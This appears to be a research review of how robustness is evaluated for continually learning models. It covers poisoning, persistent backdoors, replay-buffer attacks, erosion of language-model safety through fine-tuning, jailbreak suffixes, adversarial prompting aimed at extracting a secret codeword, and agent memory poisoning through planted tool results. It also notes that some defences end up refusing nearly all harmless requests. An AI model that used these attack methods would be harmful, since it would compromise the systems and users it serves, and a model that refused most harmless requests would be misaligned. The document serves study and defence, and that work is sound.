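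Zhou and Hua's defence, AIR, stores no earlier adversarial examples. Instead, it alters the current ones by adding noise, cropping or rotating them, and blending them in pairs, then trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on these images. Zhou and Hua trained a model on CIFAR-10 against PGD and then against FGSM. Final accuracy under PGD was 17.14% with plain adversarial training, 43.00% with AIR and 42.56% with training on both attacks together. Under FGSM, plain adversarial training did better than AIR, with 60.24% accuracy compared with 52.26%.

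PGD and FGSM had the same limit here, so they search the same set of allowed changes in different ways. The plain model therefore mostly learned to resist a weaker search rather than a new threat. Zhou and Hua tested sequences of only two or three steps, and some of these counted clean images as a step, so their results provide little evidence about long sequences of different attacks.

*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) tested longer sequences with less data. Its defence, CAD, gets ten examples per class of each new attack and keeps only an average representation for each class and attack. A small extra network sets the relative weight of the defence and the original classifier. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the attacks so far fell from 94.5% after the first attack to 78.2% after nine. On ImageNet-100, CAD was 88.1% accurate on clean images, compared with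 89.8% for the undefended model.

CAD's figures can't be compared with AIR's, because CAD's attacker knows the original classifier but not the defence. The test images fool the original classifier, so the experiment measures how well those attacks transfer to the defended system. An attacker who knew about the extra network could try to make it classify an altered image as clean, which would send the image to the undefended classifier. Wang, Ling and colleagues don't report testing this.

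The same caution applies to *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the defender also gets only a few examples of each attack. The method pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries, replays artificial features that imitate past attacks, and balances training across attacks. On ImageNet-1K, it kept between 24.91% and 28.33% accuracy on each of ten attacks, while the competing method SSEAT kept between 19.81% and 23.14% (*Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”*, 2026).

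Some of the other results in the supplement look wrong. For all seven methods in one comparison, accuracy is higher at a limit of 16/255 than at 8/255, and higher after 50 PGD steps than after 20. Reversing the order of the four column headings would fix both problems, but it would give the new method 55.78% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, far above the 33.53% and 34.82% the supplement reports for PGD elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the method has 70.77% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 68.43% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, although AutoAttack should normally be at least as strong. The supplement leaves adaptive attacks to future work. The method's lead over its competitors may be real, but these figures are weak evidence of how robust it is.

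### Why this doesn't measure robustness across tasks

In the min-max formula for adversarial training, a sequence of attacks changes the set of allowed perturbations $\mathcal{S}$ but not the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, while a sequence of tasks changes $\mathcal{D}$ and usually not $\mathcal{S}$. When a new attack arrives, the defenders in these four studies can train on images from every class, or at least from a random selection of classes. A continual learner on task 4 of Split-CIFAR10 sees only frogs and horses, plus any images in its buffer.

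The attack sequences also add no new classes. Adversarial images of new classes lower a continual learner's scores for old ones, but this is less of a problem for a model that sees all the classes in every update. AIR kept 43.00% accuracy under PGD without storing earlier adversarial examples. In the class-incremental experiments of Mi and colleagues, adversarial training without a buffer gave 15.65% accuracy. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the networks and methods differ.

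To measure both kinds of change, an evaluator needs a separate result for each combination of checkpoint, task and attack. Split-CIFAR10 has 15 combinations of checkpoint and task, so four attacks would require 60 results.

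## Testing attacks on training data and replay memory

Every new task gives an attacker another chance to interfere with training. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after task $t$, $D_t$ the training data for that task, and $B_{t-1}$ the replay buffer left over from earlier tasks. Then

$$\theta_t=\text{Train}(\theta_{t-1},\,D_t,\,B_{t-1}).$$

If someone alters $D_2$, the change can reach every later checkpoint through the weights, and also through the replay buffer if the method stores any of the altered examples. The risk of poisoning also grows with the number of updates. If outsiders have a 1% chance of tampering with each weekly update, independently of the other weeks, the chance of at least one poisoned update in a year is about 41%.

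Attacks on test inputs can't reveal this weakness, because they start from a finished checkpoint. Even on a poisoned model, they can miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears in the input. In one study below, the trigger is a black square of 4 by 4 pixels. Turning a bright pixel black changes its value by far more than 8/255, so PGD with that limit can't make this change.

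### Matched clean and poisoned runs

To measure the damage, an evaluator needs to know what the same model would have learned from clean data:

1. Tune the method on clean data, then fix all its settings, the task order and the buffer size.
2. For each seed, train a clean run and save every checkpoint, along with the buffer and the state of the random number generators.
3. Start the poisoned run from the clean checkpoint saved just before the attack, so that the two runs differ only in what the attacker changed.
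4. Train a control run with a harmless change of the same size, such as random noise with the same limit.
5. Test all the runs on the same clean test images after every task.
6. Subtract the results seed by seed, and report the mean and spread of the differences.

Pairing clean and poisoned runs by seed makes small effects easier to detect. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, comparing five clean runs with five unrelated poisoned runs gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the difference. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.85 points. But using the same seed doesn't guarantee a close match. Adding poisoned images instead of replacing clean ones shifts every later training batch, and some GPU operations give slightly different results each time. Training the clean run twice with the same seed shows how much of the difference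 is noise.

Let $R_{i,j}$ be an entry in the clean run's accuracy matrix, $\tilde R_{i,j}$ the same entry for the poisoned run, and $q$ the poisoned task. The damage in each cell is $D_{i,j}=R_{i,j}-\tilde R_{i,j}$, and three averages matter most:

$$D_{\text{earlier}}=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j<q}D_{T,j},\qquad D_{\text{poisoned}}=D_{T,q},\qquad D_{\text{later}}=\frac{1}{T-q}\sum_{j>q}D_{j,j}$$

The last one uses accuracy measured immediately after learning each later task, because final accuracy would combine the effects of failing to learn a task and forgetting it. Evaluators should also publish the final accuracies on later tasks.

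### What a paper has to declare

A percentage of poisoned data is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. *PACOL* poisons up to 5% of the training data in each attacked task. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak and colleagues also describe an attack on 5% of the data, but this is 5% of the whole dataset, or half of the attacked task's data. An evaluation should report the poisoned share of both the attacked task and the whole dataset, list the tasks the attacker can poison, and state what the attacker knows about the method, the buffer and future classes.

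The main studies differ on all of these:

| Study | What the attacker changes | Share of the attacked data | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PACOL* | Pixels in two later tasks | 1% to 5% | Data like the target task's, and the model or a substitute |
| *BrainWash* | Pixels in the newest task | Usually all | The current model and the newest task's data |
| Guo and colleagues | Training code, or one task's training | About 5% of images in the main test | Control of the code or of that task's training |
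| Pawlak and colleagues | Image quality in one task | Half or all | That task's data |
| Kluss and Bunzel | Labels, images or pixels of one class | All, or just under half for pixel changes | A label from another task, and for four attacks the model and method |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Which stored examples the system replays | No data changed | Control of the replay sampler, buffer labels and logged losses |
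| Ariffin and colleagues | Stored labels or feature values | All labels, or some examples | Write access to the buffer |

### Damage to earlier tasks

*PACOL* tests whether poison in tasks 4 and 5 can make a model forget task 1. It compares two attacks. One inserts task 1 images with wrong labels. The other, PACOL itself, keeps all labels correct and makes bounded changes to the new tasks' images, chosen so that they push the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled images would. With 3% poison and a method that replays generated images, accuracy on task 1 was, in percent:

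| Benchmark | Clean run | PACOL, with access to the model | Mislabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 84.7 | 22.4 |
| Split MNIST | 87.1 | 68.0 | 8.9 |
| Split-SVHN | 71.0 | 65.0 | 20.1 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 71.9 |

Mislabelled images are much more harmful than PACOL on digits, but neither attack does much damage on Split-CIFAR10. On Split MNIST, PACOL lowered task 1 accuracy by 19 points but average accuracy over all five tasks by less than four, so an evaluator should report each task separately.

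*BrainWash* includes the control that many studies leave out, random noise with the same limit as the attack. These are its results on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with task labels and $\epsilon=0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives backward transfer, with accuracy on the newest task in brackets:

| Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious attacker | Reckless attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 (68.3) | −12.2 (57.5) | −24.7 (42.2) | −29.1 (25.5) |
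| ANCL | −0.1 (81.5) | −3.6 (68.5) | −6.2 (53.8) | −30.4 (44.3) |
| RWalk | −6.0 (70.1) | −25.5 (48.8) | −32.5 (47.0) | −21.6 (53.5) |

Like EWC, ANCL and RWalk are weight-penalty methods. For EWC, the reckless attack increases forgetting by 23.9 points over the clean run, while random noise increases it by 7.0. For RWalk, random noise does more damage than the reckless attack, so comparing the attack only with the clean run would attribute to the attack damage that any strong noise can cause.

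The limit is also nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for test images. At $\epsilon=0.1$, still about three times the usual one, the reckless attack lowered EWC's backward transfer only to −12.6, and random noise had no visible effect. Even the "cautious" attack is not very discreet, as it lowered EWC's accuracy on the newest task by 26 points at the larger limit. A defender might still miss this drop, because nobody knows in advance how accurate a model should be on a new task.

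### Damage that spreads from one task

In Pawlak and colleagues' study, the attacker degrades one task's images with ordinary corruptions such as blur but leaves the labels correct. The table shows final percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after the attacker poisons the third of five tasks. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) and EWC store no old images.

| Training | Corrupted classes in task 3 | Tasks 1–2 | Task 3 | Tasks 4–5 | All tasks |
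|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| All data together | One | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF | Both | 59.1 | 39.9 | 65.4 | 57.8 |
| LwF | One | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| EWC | None | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| EWC | Both | 15.0 | 4.2 | 29.5 | 18.6 |

When the model trains on all the data together, the damage stays within the poisoned task. With LwF, corrupting one class lowers accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones. Corrupting both classes does less harm, although it alters twice as many images. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that when only one class is blurred, the model learns to detect blur instead of the animals, and that this shortcut hinders later learning.

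The last row shows that overall accuracy can hide an attack's effect. EWC lost 15.8 points on the poisoned task, yet its overall accuracy rose slightly, probably because a model that rarely predicts the poisoned classes mistakes other images for them less often. EWC performs so badly here even without poison that its results are weak evidence about the attack.

How much the damage from poisoning spreads to later tasks also depends on the method and its settings. On CIFAR-100, corrupting half the classes in one task lowered final accuracy on later tasks by 7.4 points with LwF but only 0.4 with EWC. Strengthening LwF's protection of old knowledge made the poison less harmful to later tasks but more harmful to earlier ones. An evaluator who tries only one setting could therefore think it prevents damage when it only moves the damage to other tasks.

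### Blocking a later task

Kluss and Bunzel ran their six attacks on plasticity against iCaRL, ER-ACE and the version of DER that adds a feature extractor at each step. They report 4,480 simulations, although the runs they list add up to 4,500. Half of these are clean runs for comparison.

Crude relabeling had the clearest effect. When all the images of one CIFAR-10 class carried the label of the next class, accuracy on that next class fell for all three methods in most positions, by up to 40% for DER. On MNIST, the largest drop was 62%. Replacing the images of one class with those of a later class had less consistent effects. It increased forgetting for all three methods but didn't lower DER's accuracy on the later class.

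Two of the four attacks that make small pixel changes reduced accuracy to almost zero, but they altered the training images of the class they were meant to block. These results show that poisoned data is hard to learn from, but not that poison can stop a model from learning a clean class. In the other two attacks, the poisoned class came first and the later class was clean. One of these had no effect on DER and raised iCaRL's accuracy on the later class in five of eight positions. The other lowered DER's accuracy in four of eight positions, and the loss of plasticity was at most 10%. Kluss and Bunzel have shown that swapped labels can block later learning, but their evidence that nearly invisible changes can do so is weak.

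For each setting, the results are averages of ten attacked runs and ten clean runs, which varied through PyTorch's own randomness. Matching attacked and clean runs by random seed might have made the small effects clearer. The fixed seed controlled only the class order, which stayed the same throughout, so some of the differences between positions in that order may come from the classes themselves.

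### Backdoors after later updates

For a backdoor, accuracy on clean images measures only how well the attack stays hidden. The main metric is the attack success rate at each checkpoint $i$:

$$\text{ASR}_i=\Pr\big[f_i(x+\text{trigger})=c^{*}\ \big|\ y\neq c^{*}\big]$$

Here $c^{*}$ is the attacker's chosen class. The condition $y\neq c^{*}$ excludes images that already belong to that class, which would count as successes even without a backdoor. The evaluator should also run triggered images through the matched clean model, because ordinary errors can also count as successes. On a two-class task, a clean model with 64% accuracy assigns the attacker's label to about 36% of the other class's images if its errors are evenly spread between the classes.

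*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tracked attack success rates as models learned more tasks. With LwF on Split-CIFAR10, three ordinary backdoors planted in task 1 worked at first and then faded. Their success rates still averaged 73% to 75% over the five tasks. Such averages can mislead because an attack that succeeds 75% of the time after every task can have the same average as one that falls from 100% to 40%, although only the first remains a serious threat.

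The researchers' own two attacks lasted much longer, averaging 90% and 92%. One changes the code that computes the training loss, so it affects every task. The other interferes with training on a single task and concentrates the backdoor in the weights that matter most for that task. Later training tends to change these weights least, partly because many continual learning methods protect them. When the researchers placed the same backdoor in randomly chosen weights, it failed from task 2 onwards.

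The single-task version reached success rates of at least 82% with all six learning methods on three benchmarks, while average clean accuracy fell by at most about five points. In a text test with ten tasks, using a baseball player's name as the trigger still made the final model classify hockey posts as baseball posts 85% of the time. These attackers control code or training as well as data, so the results mainly concern developers who reuse someone else's code or pretrained weights. An attacker who can only submit images would have to use something closer to the ordinary backdoors that faded.

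### Attacks on the replay buffer

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin and colleagues corrupted the replay buffer of a model that learned to classify network traffic records, with eight classes introduced over four steps. When they gave every stored example a wrong label, accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, even when the buffer held only 1% of the training data.

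Without a replay buffer, the same model reached 0.52% accuracy, which is exactly the share of test records that belong to the two newest classes. Poisoning the buffer therefore seems to have removed the benefit of replay and little more. The paper concludes that the poisoned model couldn't learn even the newest classes, but it bases this on a figure that compares accuracy on all eight classes, most of them old. The poisoned model's macro-F1, an average of per-class scores from 0 to 1, was 0.2074. A model would get about that score by recognizing two of the eight classes well, which suggests that the poisoned model did learn the newest classes.

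Their backdoor makes malicious traffic with a certain timing pattern look harmless. It succeeded on 95% to 100% of such traffic in most tests, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%. Macro-F1 fell from 0.9957 in the clean reference run to 0.9679 in the attacked run with a 1% buffer. The drop may come from buffer size rather than the attack, because the paper's clean runs with a 1% buffer scored only 0.9352 and 0.9468. One class has just two test records, which can move macro-F1 by up to 0.125, and all the runs used one seed.

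To test Amnesia, their attack on replay selection, Sharshar and colleagues used the same learner settings in clean and attacked runs and averaged the results over five seeds. On Split-CIFAR10 with 500 stored images, the accuracy of ordinary replay fell from 50.4% to 29.3% under one version of the attack and to 25.1% under the other, not far above the 20% that a model could score by classifying only the last task correctly. ER-ACE fell from 65.2% to 34.2% and 32.3% under the same two versions.

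To avoid detection by an automatic check, the attack has to keep the mix of classes in each replay batch close to the mix in the buffer. The version that reached 25.1% may change the class of at most 10% of the replayed examples, or five in a batch of 50. In the paper's measurements, however, 95% of batches used no more than about 5% of this allowance, or a quarter of one example. It is hard to see how such a small change in the class mix could halve the model's accuracy.

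The attack also chooses examples within each class, and the check doesn't cover that choice. The choice might explain the damage, but in a separate test with ER-ACE, favouring high-loss examples without controlling the class mix raised accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. Sharshar and colleagues found large drops for four methods on four datasets, so replay selection probably deserves protection, but the cause remains unclear. An evaluator could record every replayed image, then repeat the attack with the class mix fixed, varying only which examples are chosen within each class.

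### How realistic should the attacker be?

Pawlak and colleagues object that the attackers in most earlier studies have access to several tasks or to the model during training. In their example, a company trains on data from many suppliers, and one supplier can't see the others' data or the model and doesn't know when the company will use its data. They argue that research should start with this limited attacker, partly because the many different assumptions in earlier work make defences hard to design.

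The objection is strong for outside suppliers but weaker for insiders. Kluss and Bunzel point to malicious employees, compromised databases and outsourced training, and note that a company may collect data for future tasks long before using it. Some of the missing knowledge is also easy to replace. BrainWash reconstructs approximate images of old classes from the model, and attacks using these images caused about as much forgetting as attacks using real old data, between 28 and 29 points in both cases. In *PACOL*'s Split MNIST test with 1% poison, an attacker with the real model lowered task 1 accuracy to 71.9%, and one with only a substitute model lowered it to 72.5%. Both attackers needed data resembling task 1, which is easy to find for birds and cats but much harder for a hospital's private scans.

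How realistic an attacker is also depends on how much of the data it must control, not just on how much it knows. The attacker in Pawlak and colleagues' study knows very little but has to control a large part of a task. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of the images in the affected classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them. PACOL's attacker knows far more but alters at most 5% of the images in two tasks. Given the right information, a supplier who provides one image in twenty could carry out PACOL's attack but not the one in Pawlak and colleagues' study.

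The right attacker therefore depends on whether a paper is testing an attack or a defence. An attack is more worrying if it succeeds with little knowledge and control, so attack papers should give the attacker as little of both as possible. Defences should be tested against a strong attacker, because a defence is more convincing if it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. These worst-case tests don't measure how likely an attack is in practice.

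Testing with the limited attacker can also make a method look safer than it is. Pawlak and colleagues found their attack less useful against methods with a replay buffer, but they acknowledge that poisoning only one task guarantees clean stored examples from all earlier tasks, which they call unrealistic. The results of Ariffin and colleagues show that a method's apparent safety can depend heavily on this guarantee.

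### Defences and adaptive attackers

Few of these studies test a defence, and fewer let the attacker respond to it:

| Defence | Result | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for unusual training images (*PACOL*) | Caught up to 98.5% of mislabelled digits but 7.8% of PACOL's | No |
| Stronger weight penalty (*BrainWash*) | Slightly less forgetting, much lower overall performance | No |
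| Detecting and undoing poisoned tasks (Pawlak and colleagues) | Detected 80% or 60% of poisoned tasks | No |
| SentiNet, which looks for image regions that control the prediction (Guo and colleagues) | Backdoor success fell from 90% to 89.5% | Yes |
| I-BAU, which searches for triggers and retrains against them (Guo and colleagues) | Backdoor success fell from 90% to 88% | Yes |

The filter results are for one type of filter on pairs of rotated digits. Other filters also caught few of PACOL's images in that test, even though PACOL wasn't designed to evade them, so defeating these defences didn't require an adaptive attack.

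Pawlak and colleagues' defence saves the weights before each task and measures how much the network's internal responses change during training. If the change is larger than on a task known to be clean, the system restores the old weights and skips the new task. Its overall detection accuracy was 92.3% when the attacker corrupted all classes in a task and 86.2% when the attacker corrupted half. But 92% of the test tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would also be 92% accurate.

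If 80 of 1,000 tasks were poisoned and fully corrupted, the published rates imply that the detector would catch 64 of them and raise about 61 false alarms. If the 80 were only half corrupted, it would catch 48 and raise about 106 false alarms. With each false alarm, the model skips a clean task and doesn't learn its classes. An attacker might exploit this by submitting harmless but unusual data to trigger an alarm.

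In an adaptive test, the attacker would know the detector's threshold and adjust the poison to stay below it, and the evaluator would measure how much damage the attack could still do. Milder corruption would probably be harder to detect, but it did less harm in the original experiments, so the defence might limit the damage even if it rarely detected an attack.

Guo and colleagues adapted their backdoor to SentiNet and I-BAU by adding a term to the training loss for each defence. Neither defence had much effect on the adapted attack, but the results don't show whether either would have stopped the original. Testing both versions would show whether each defence failed only because the attack was adapted to it.

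Mathematical guarantees are also limited so far. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proposes a defence that checks tasks against each other, and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. The proof covers an attacker who poisons a few tasks and then stops, but not a supplier who keeps poisoning one task in twenty indefinitely.

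## Testing language models and agents that keep learning

A language model can keep learning in three main ways. Engineers can fine-tune all its weights on new examples, freeze the weights and train a small added module, or leave the weights alone and let the model store notes to read later. The added module is usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a large weight matrix $W$.

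The attacks are different too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other document that the model reads while working for someone else. Both can use any text, so there is no natural equivalent of $\epsilon$. An evaluator has to limit the attacker's effort instead, for example by capping the number of attempts.

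That limit has a large effect. If an attack works on 2% of independent attempts, the chance that it works at least once in 50 attempts is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared successive versions of models that write code. The set of model families that had significantly narrowed the gap between working code and secure code changed when the study counted 50 attempts instead of one.

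### The matrix with safety columns

The accuracy matrix still works if each row is an update and each column is a skill or a safety test. These figures, in percent, are invented:

| After training on | Medicine | Law | Code | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Planted instructions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40 | 45 | 30 | 95 | 97 | 80 |
| Medicine | 62 | 46 | 29 | 84 | 98 | 74 |
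| Law | 60 | 66 | 28 | 70 | 98 | 65 |
| Code | 59 | 64 | 55 | 52 | 99 | 51 |

This model now refuses 52% of harmful requests, down from 95%, even though it has forgotten almost nothing by the usual measure, with a backward transfer of only −2.5 on the three skills.

The model learned to refuse before the first update, so the safety columns have no diagonal entry to compare with, and the evaluator needs to add a row for the original model. If $S_0$ is the original model's safety score and $S_t$ is its score after update $t$, the final loss after $T$ updates is $S_0-S_T$, and the worst loss at any point is $\max_t(S_0-S_t)$. The worst loss matters if people use the model between updates.

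### Refusals after repeated fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) recounts. More recent studies measure the effects of several successive updates.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. They tested it after every update on a combined safety score from 0 to 100, averaged over five seeds:

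| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor works somewhat like DGP. It finds the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safe answers and removes most of each update's component along them. If the refusal rate still falls more than 5% below its starting value, SafeAnchor briefly retrains the model on safety examples. After three updates, the method had lowered performance on the new subjects by only 1.3 points. The order of the first three subjects made little difference to LoRA alone, which ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

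The safety score averages the refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias. Losing every refusal could lower this average by at most 33.3 points, but it fell by 66.5 with LoRA alone. Truthfulness and bias must therefore have become much worse too, which is surprising after training on ordinary subjects. The three scores would have to be published separately for each update to show what happened.

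Guo, Wu and Yiu also attacked the models after the third update by adding optimized strings of text to 100 harmful prompts. Models updated with LoRA alone refused 31.2% of the prompts, and those updated with SafeAnchor refused 78.4%. Both refusal rates are probably too high, because the attack used only 20 search steps per string, compared with 500 in the full attack.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured refusals and forgetting in the same runs. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The attack success rates are averages over the four checkpoints and three seeds:

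| Model | Attack success (%) | Backward transfer on skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | −1.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | −18.5 |

LLaMA lost none of its skills on average but had the highest attack success rate, while Qwen3 forgot the most and had the lowest. Before any fine-tuning, the rate was 3.2% for LLaMA and 2.1% for Qwen2.5. Testing only skills would have missed most of the damage. The averages over checkpoints don't show whether the damage grew with each update or came mostly from one. LLaMA's standard deviation was 22.5 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute to differences between the four stages.

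Methods that preserve a model's skills don't reliably preserve its refusal of harmful requests. EWC roughly halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5, to 17.4%, but lowered LLaMA's only to 40.2%. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, LLaMA's rate was slightly higher with EWC than without it.

Bach and colleagues got better results by selecting which examples to train on. They kept the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median size, which lowered attack success to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, 18.3% for LLaMA and 6.0% for Qwen3. They argue that the largest gradients come from tasks with very short answers, which clash with the model's usual long replies and pull it back towards its behaviour before safety training. Part of the gain may come from training on less data, since random selection also lowered LLaMA's rate, to 31.9%.

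### Perturbed text in two task orders

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* tests skills under attack rather than refusals. Its five attack settings are PGD with five steps, PGD with ten steps, FGSM, random noise and changes to the words themselves. The study also repeated the training with the six tasks in a different order, this time testing with PGD only. These are the average scores under attack:

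| Training | First order, five attacks | Second order, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.47 | 32.34 |
| Smoothing only | 43.23 | 39.63 |
| Alignment only | 39.33 | 30.17 |
| Full AdvCL | 44.22 | 42.12 |

Smoothing is adversarial training on the embeddings, and alignment is AdvCL's shift towards the previous task. Smoothing provided most of the benefit in both orders. Alignment helped in the first order and hurt in the second. The attacks also differed between the two orders, so the order may not explain this difference.

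Replay combined with smoothing scored 45.75 in the first order, slightly above the full method. That combination stores only 2% of each earlier task's examples, so it is a sensible baseline for future methods.

### CLaaS: training against an attacker that adapts

Resistance can also improve with each update if the updates train for it. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service", trained Qwen3-8B while another model attacked it:

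1. Qwen3-8B receives a system prompt with several rules, such as never revealing a codeword.
2. The attacker sends up to three messages to make it break a rule. After each one, it learns whether the attack worked and sees the reply.
3. A short program checks each reply against the rules.
4. The conversation and its result go into a replay buffer, and the system uses the buffer to update a LoRA module while the model keeps working.

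There were 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Fallah and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each group and tested it on all five, including those it had not reached yet. The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted, averaged over nine runs, with forgetting in percentage points:

| Method | Groups not yet seen | Forgetting | Final checkpoint, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
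| Reports of past attacks in the prompt | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The last three are reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from whether each reply passed. SDPO also uses written feedback. It trains the model to imitate how a slowly updated copy of itself would answer after reading the feedback.

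By the end, the model had trained on all five groups, so the 75.2% doesn't measure performance on new scenarios. The 61.2% better indicates how well the resistance generalizes, although it includes early checkpoints with little training.

The scores also depend on how many messages the attacker may send. The untrained model resisted 54.3% of attacks with one message, 27.2% with three and 16.1% with five. An evaluator can't calculate the later figures from the first. If every message had the same independent chance of success, the model would have resisted only 16% of attacks with three messages. The actual figure is higher, probably because the attacker succeeds in the easiest scenarios first.

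Fallah and colleagues report no scores for ordinary requests or unrelated skills. A model that learned to reply very cautiously to everything might follow most of the rules and still be useless.

### Agents that learn through memory

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and many agents store summaries of past work to reuse later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on seven models experience of only harmless tasks, then tested the agents on harmful requests. Attack success rose for every model on all three benchmarks, although the models' weights never changed. On BrowserART, a test of web-browsing agents, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

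A longer prompt can also weaken a model's safety, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions, keeping the total length the same. In a version of the test where memory grew during use, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 51% of the time with the experience and 38% with the control. The content of the memories therefore seems to matter more than their length. Most of the stored notes describe how to complete a task, and few describe when to stop.

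Zhao and colleagues repeated the test every 20 steps in household tasks and found that attack success rose early and stayed high. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found an even larger change in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it built up a memory.

### Poisoned memory

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a memory, unlike those above, comes from an attacker. They added malicious text to a single tool result in an agent's first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each later task started with an empty context window, so the text could affect it only through memory or through changes the agent had already made to its environment.

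These results, in percent, are for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems and an attack not tailored to any of them:

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
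| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

The third and fourth columns show where each system is weak, and the fifth is their product. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. Letta and Graphiti rank differently in the last two columns. The attack worked in fewer runs with Letta than with Graphiti, but in the runs where it worked, it affected most of the later tasks.

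When Yang and colleagues tailored the attack to each memory system, it affected between 9% and 46% of later tasks. In a test that mixed several kinds of task and began with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory, it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system, and none on Letta. An evaluation that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to an agent with a long history.

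The effect of a planted memory also depends on what the user later asks. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted memories changed a model's answers 41% to 74% of the time when the user's request was related to the attacker's goal, and at most 1% of the time when it wasn't.

### Graders and over-refusal

An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a paragraph of text is harmful. Evaluators usually leave this to another language model or a simple rule. Suppose the true attack success rate is $p$, the grader recognizes a share $s$ of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures as successes. The measured rate is then

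$$\hat p = s\,p+f\,(1-p).$$

Fine-tuning can change $f$. For example, after training on short answers, the model might reply to harmful requests with a few useless words instead of a refusal. If this raises $f$ from 2% to 20%, with $p=5\%$ and $s=90\%$ unchanged, the measured rate rises from 6.4% to 23.5%, although the model is no more dangerous.

Errors of this size do occur. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated the number of harmful answers by a factor of two to three, and by a factor of six to sixteen for attacks carried over from another generation. *JailMeter* (2026) describes the same problem in models that agree to a request and then don't fulfil it. An evaluator should use the same version of the grader for every row and have people check a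 sample of replies from each row.

The opposite mistake is to treat a model that refuses everything as robust. *HARC* (2026) makes this point about RepBend, a defence that seemed to withstand malicious fine-tuning but also refused nearly all harmless requests in the test. In Zhao and colleagues' study, storing past refusals in an agent's memory kept the attack success rate low but also made the agent fail more harmless tasks.

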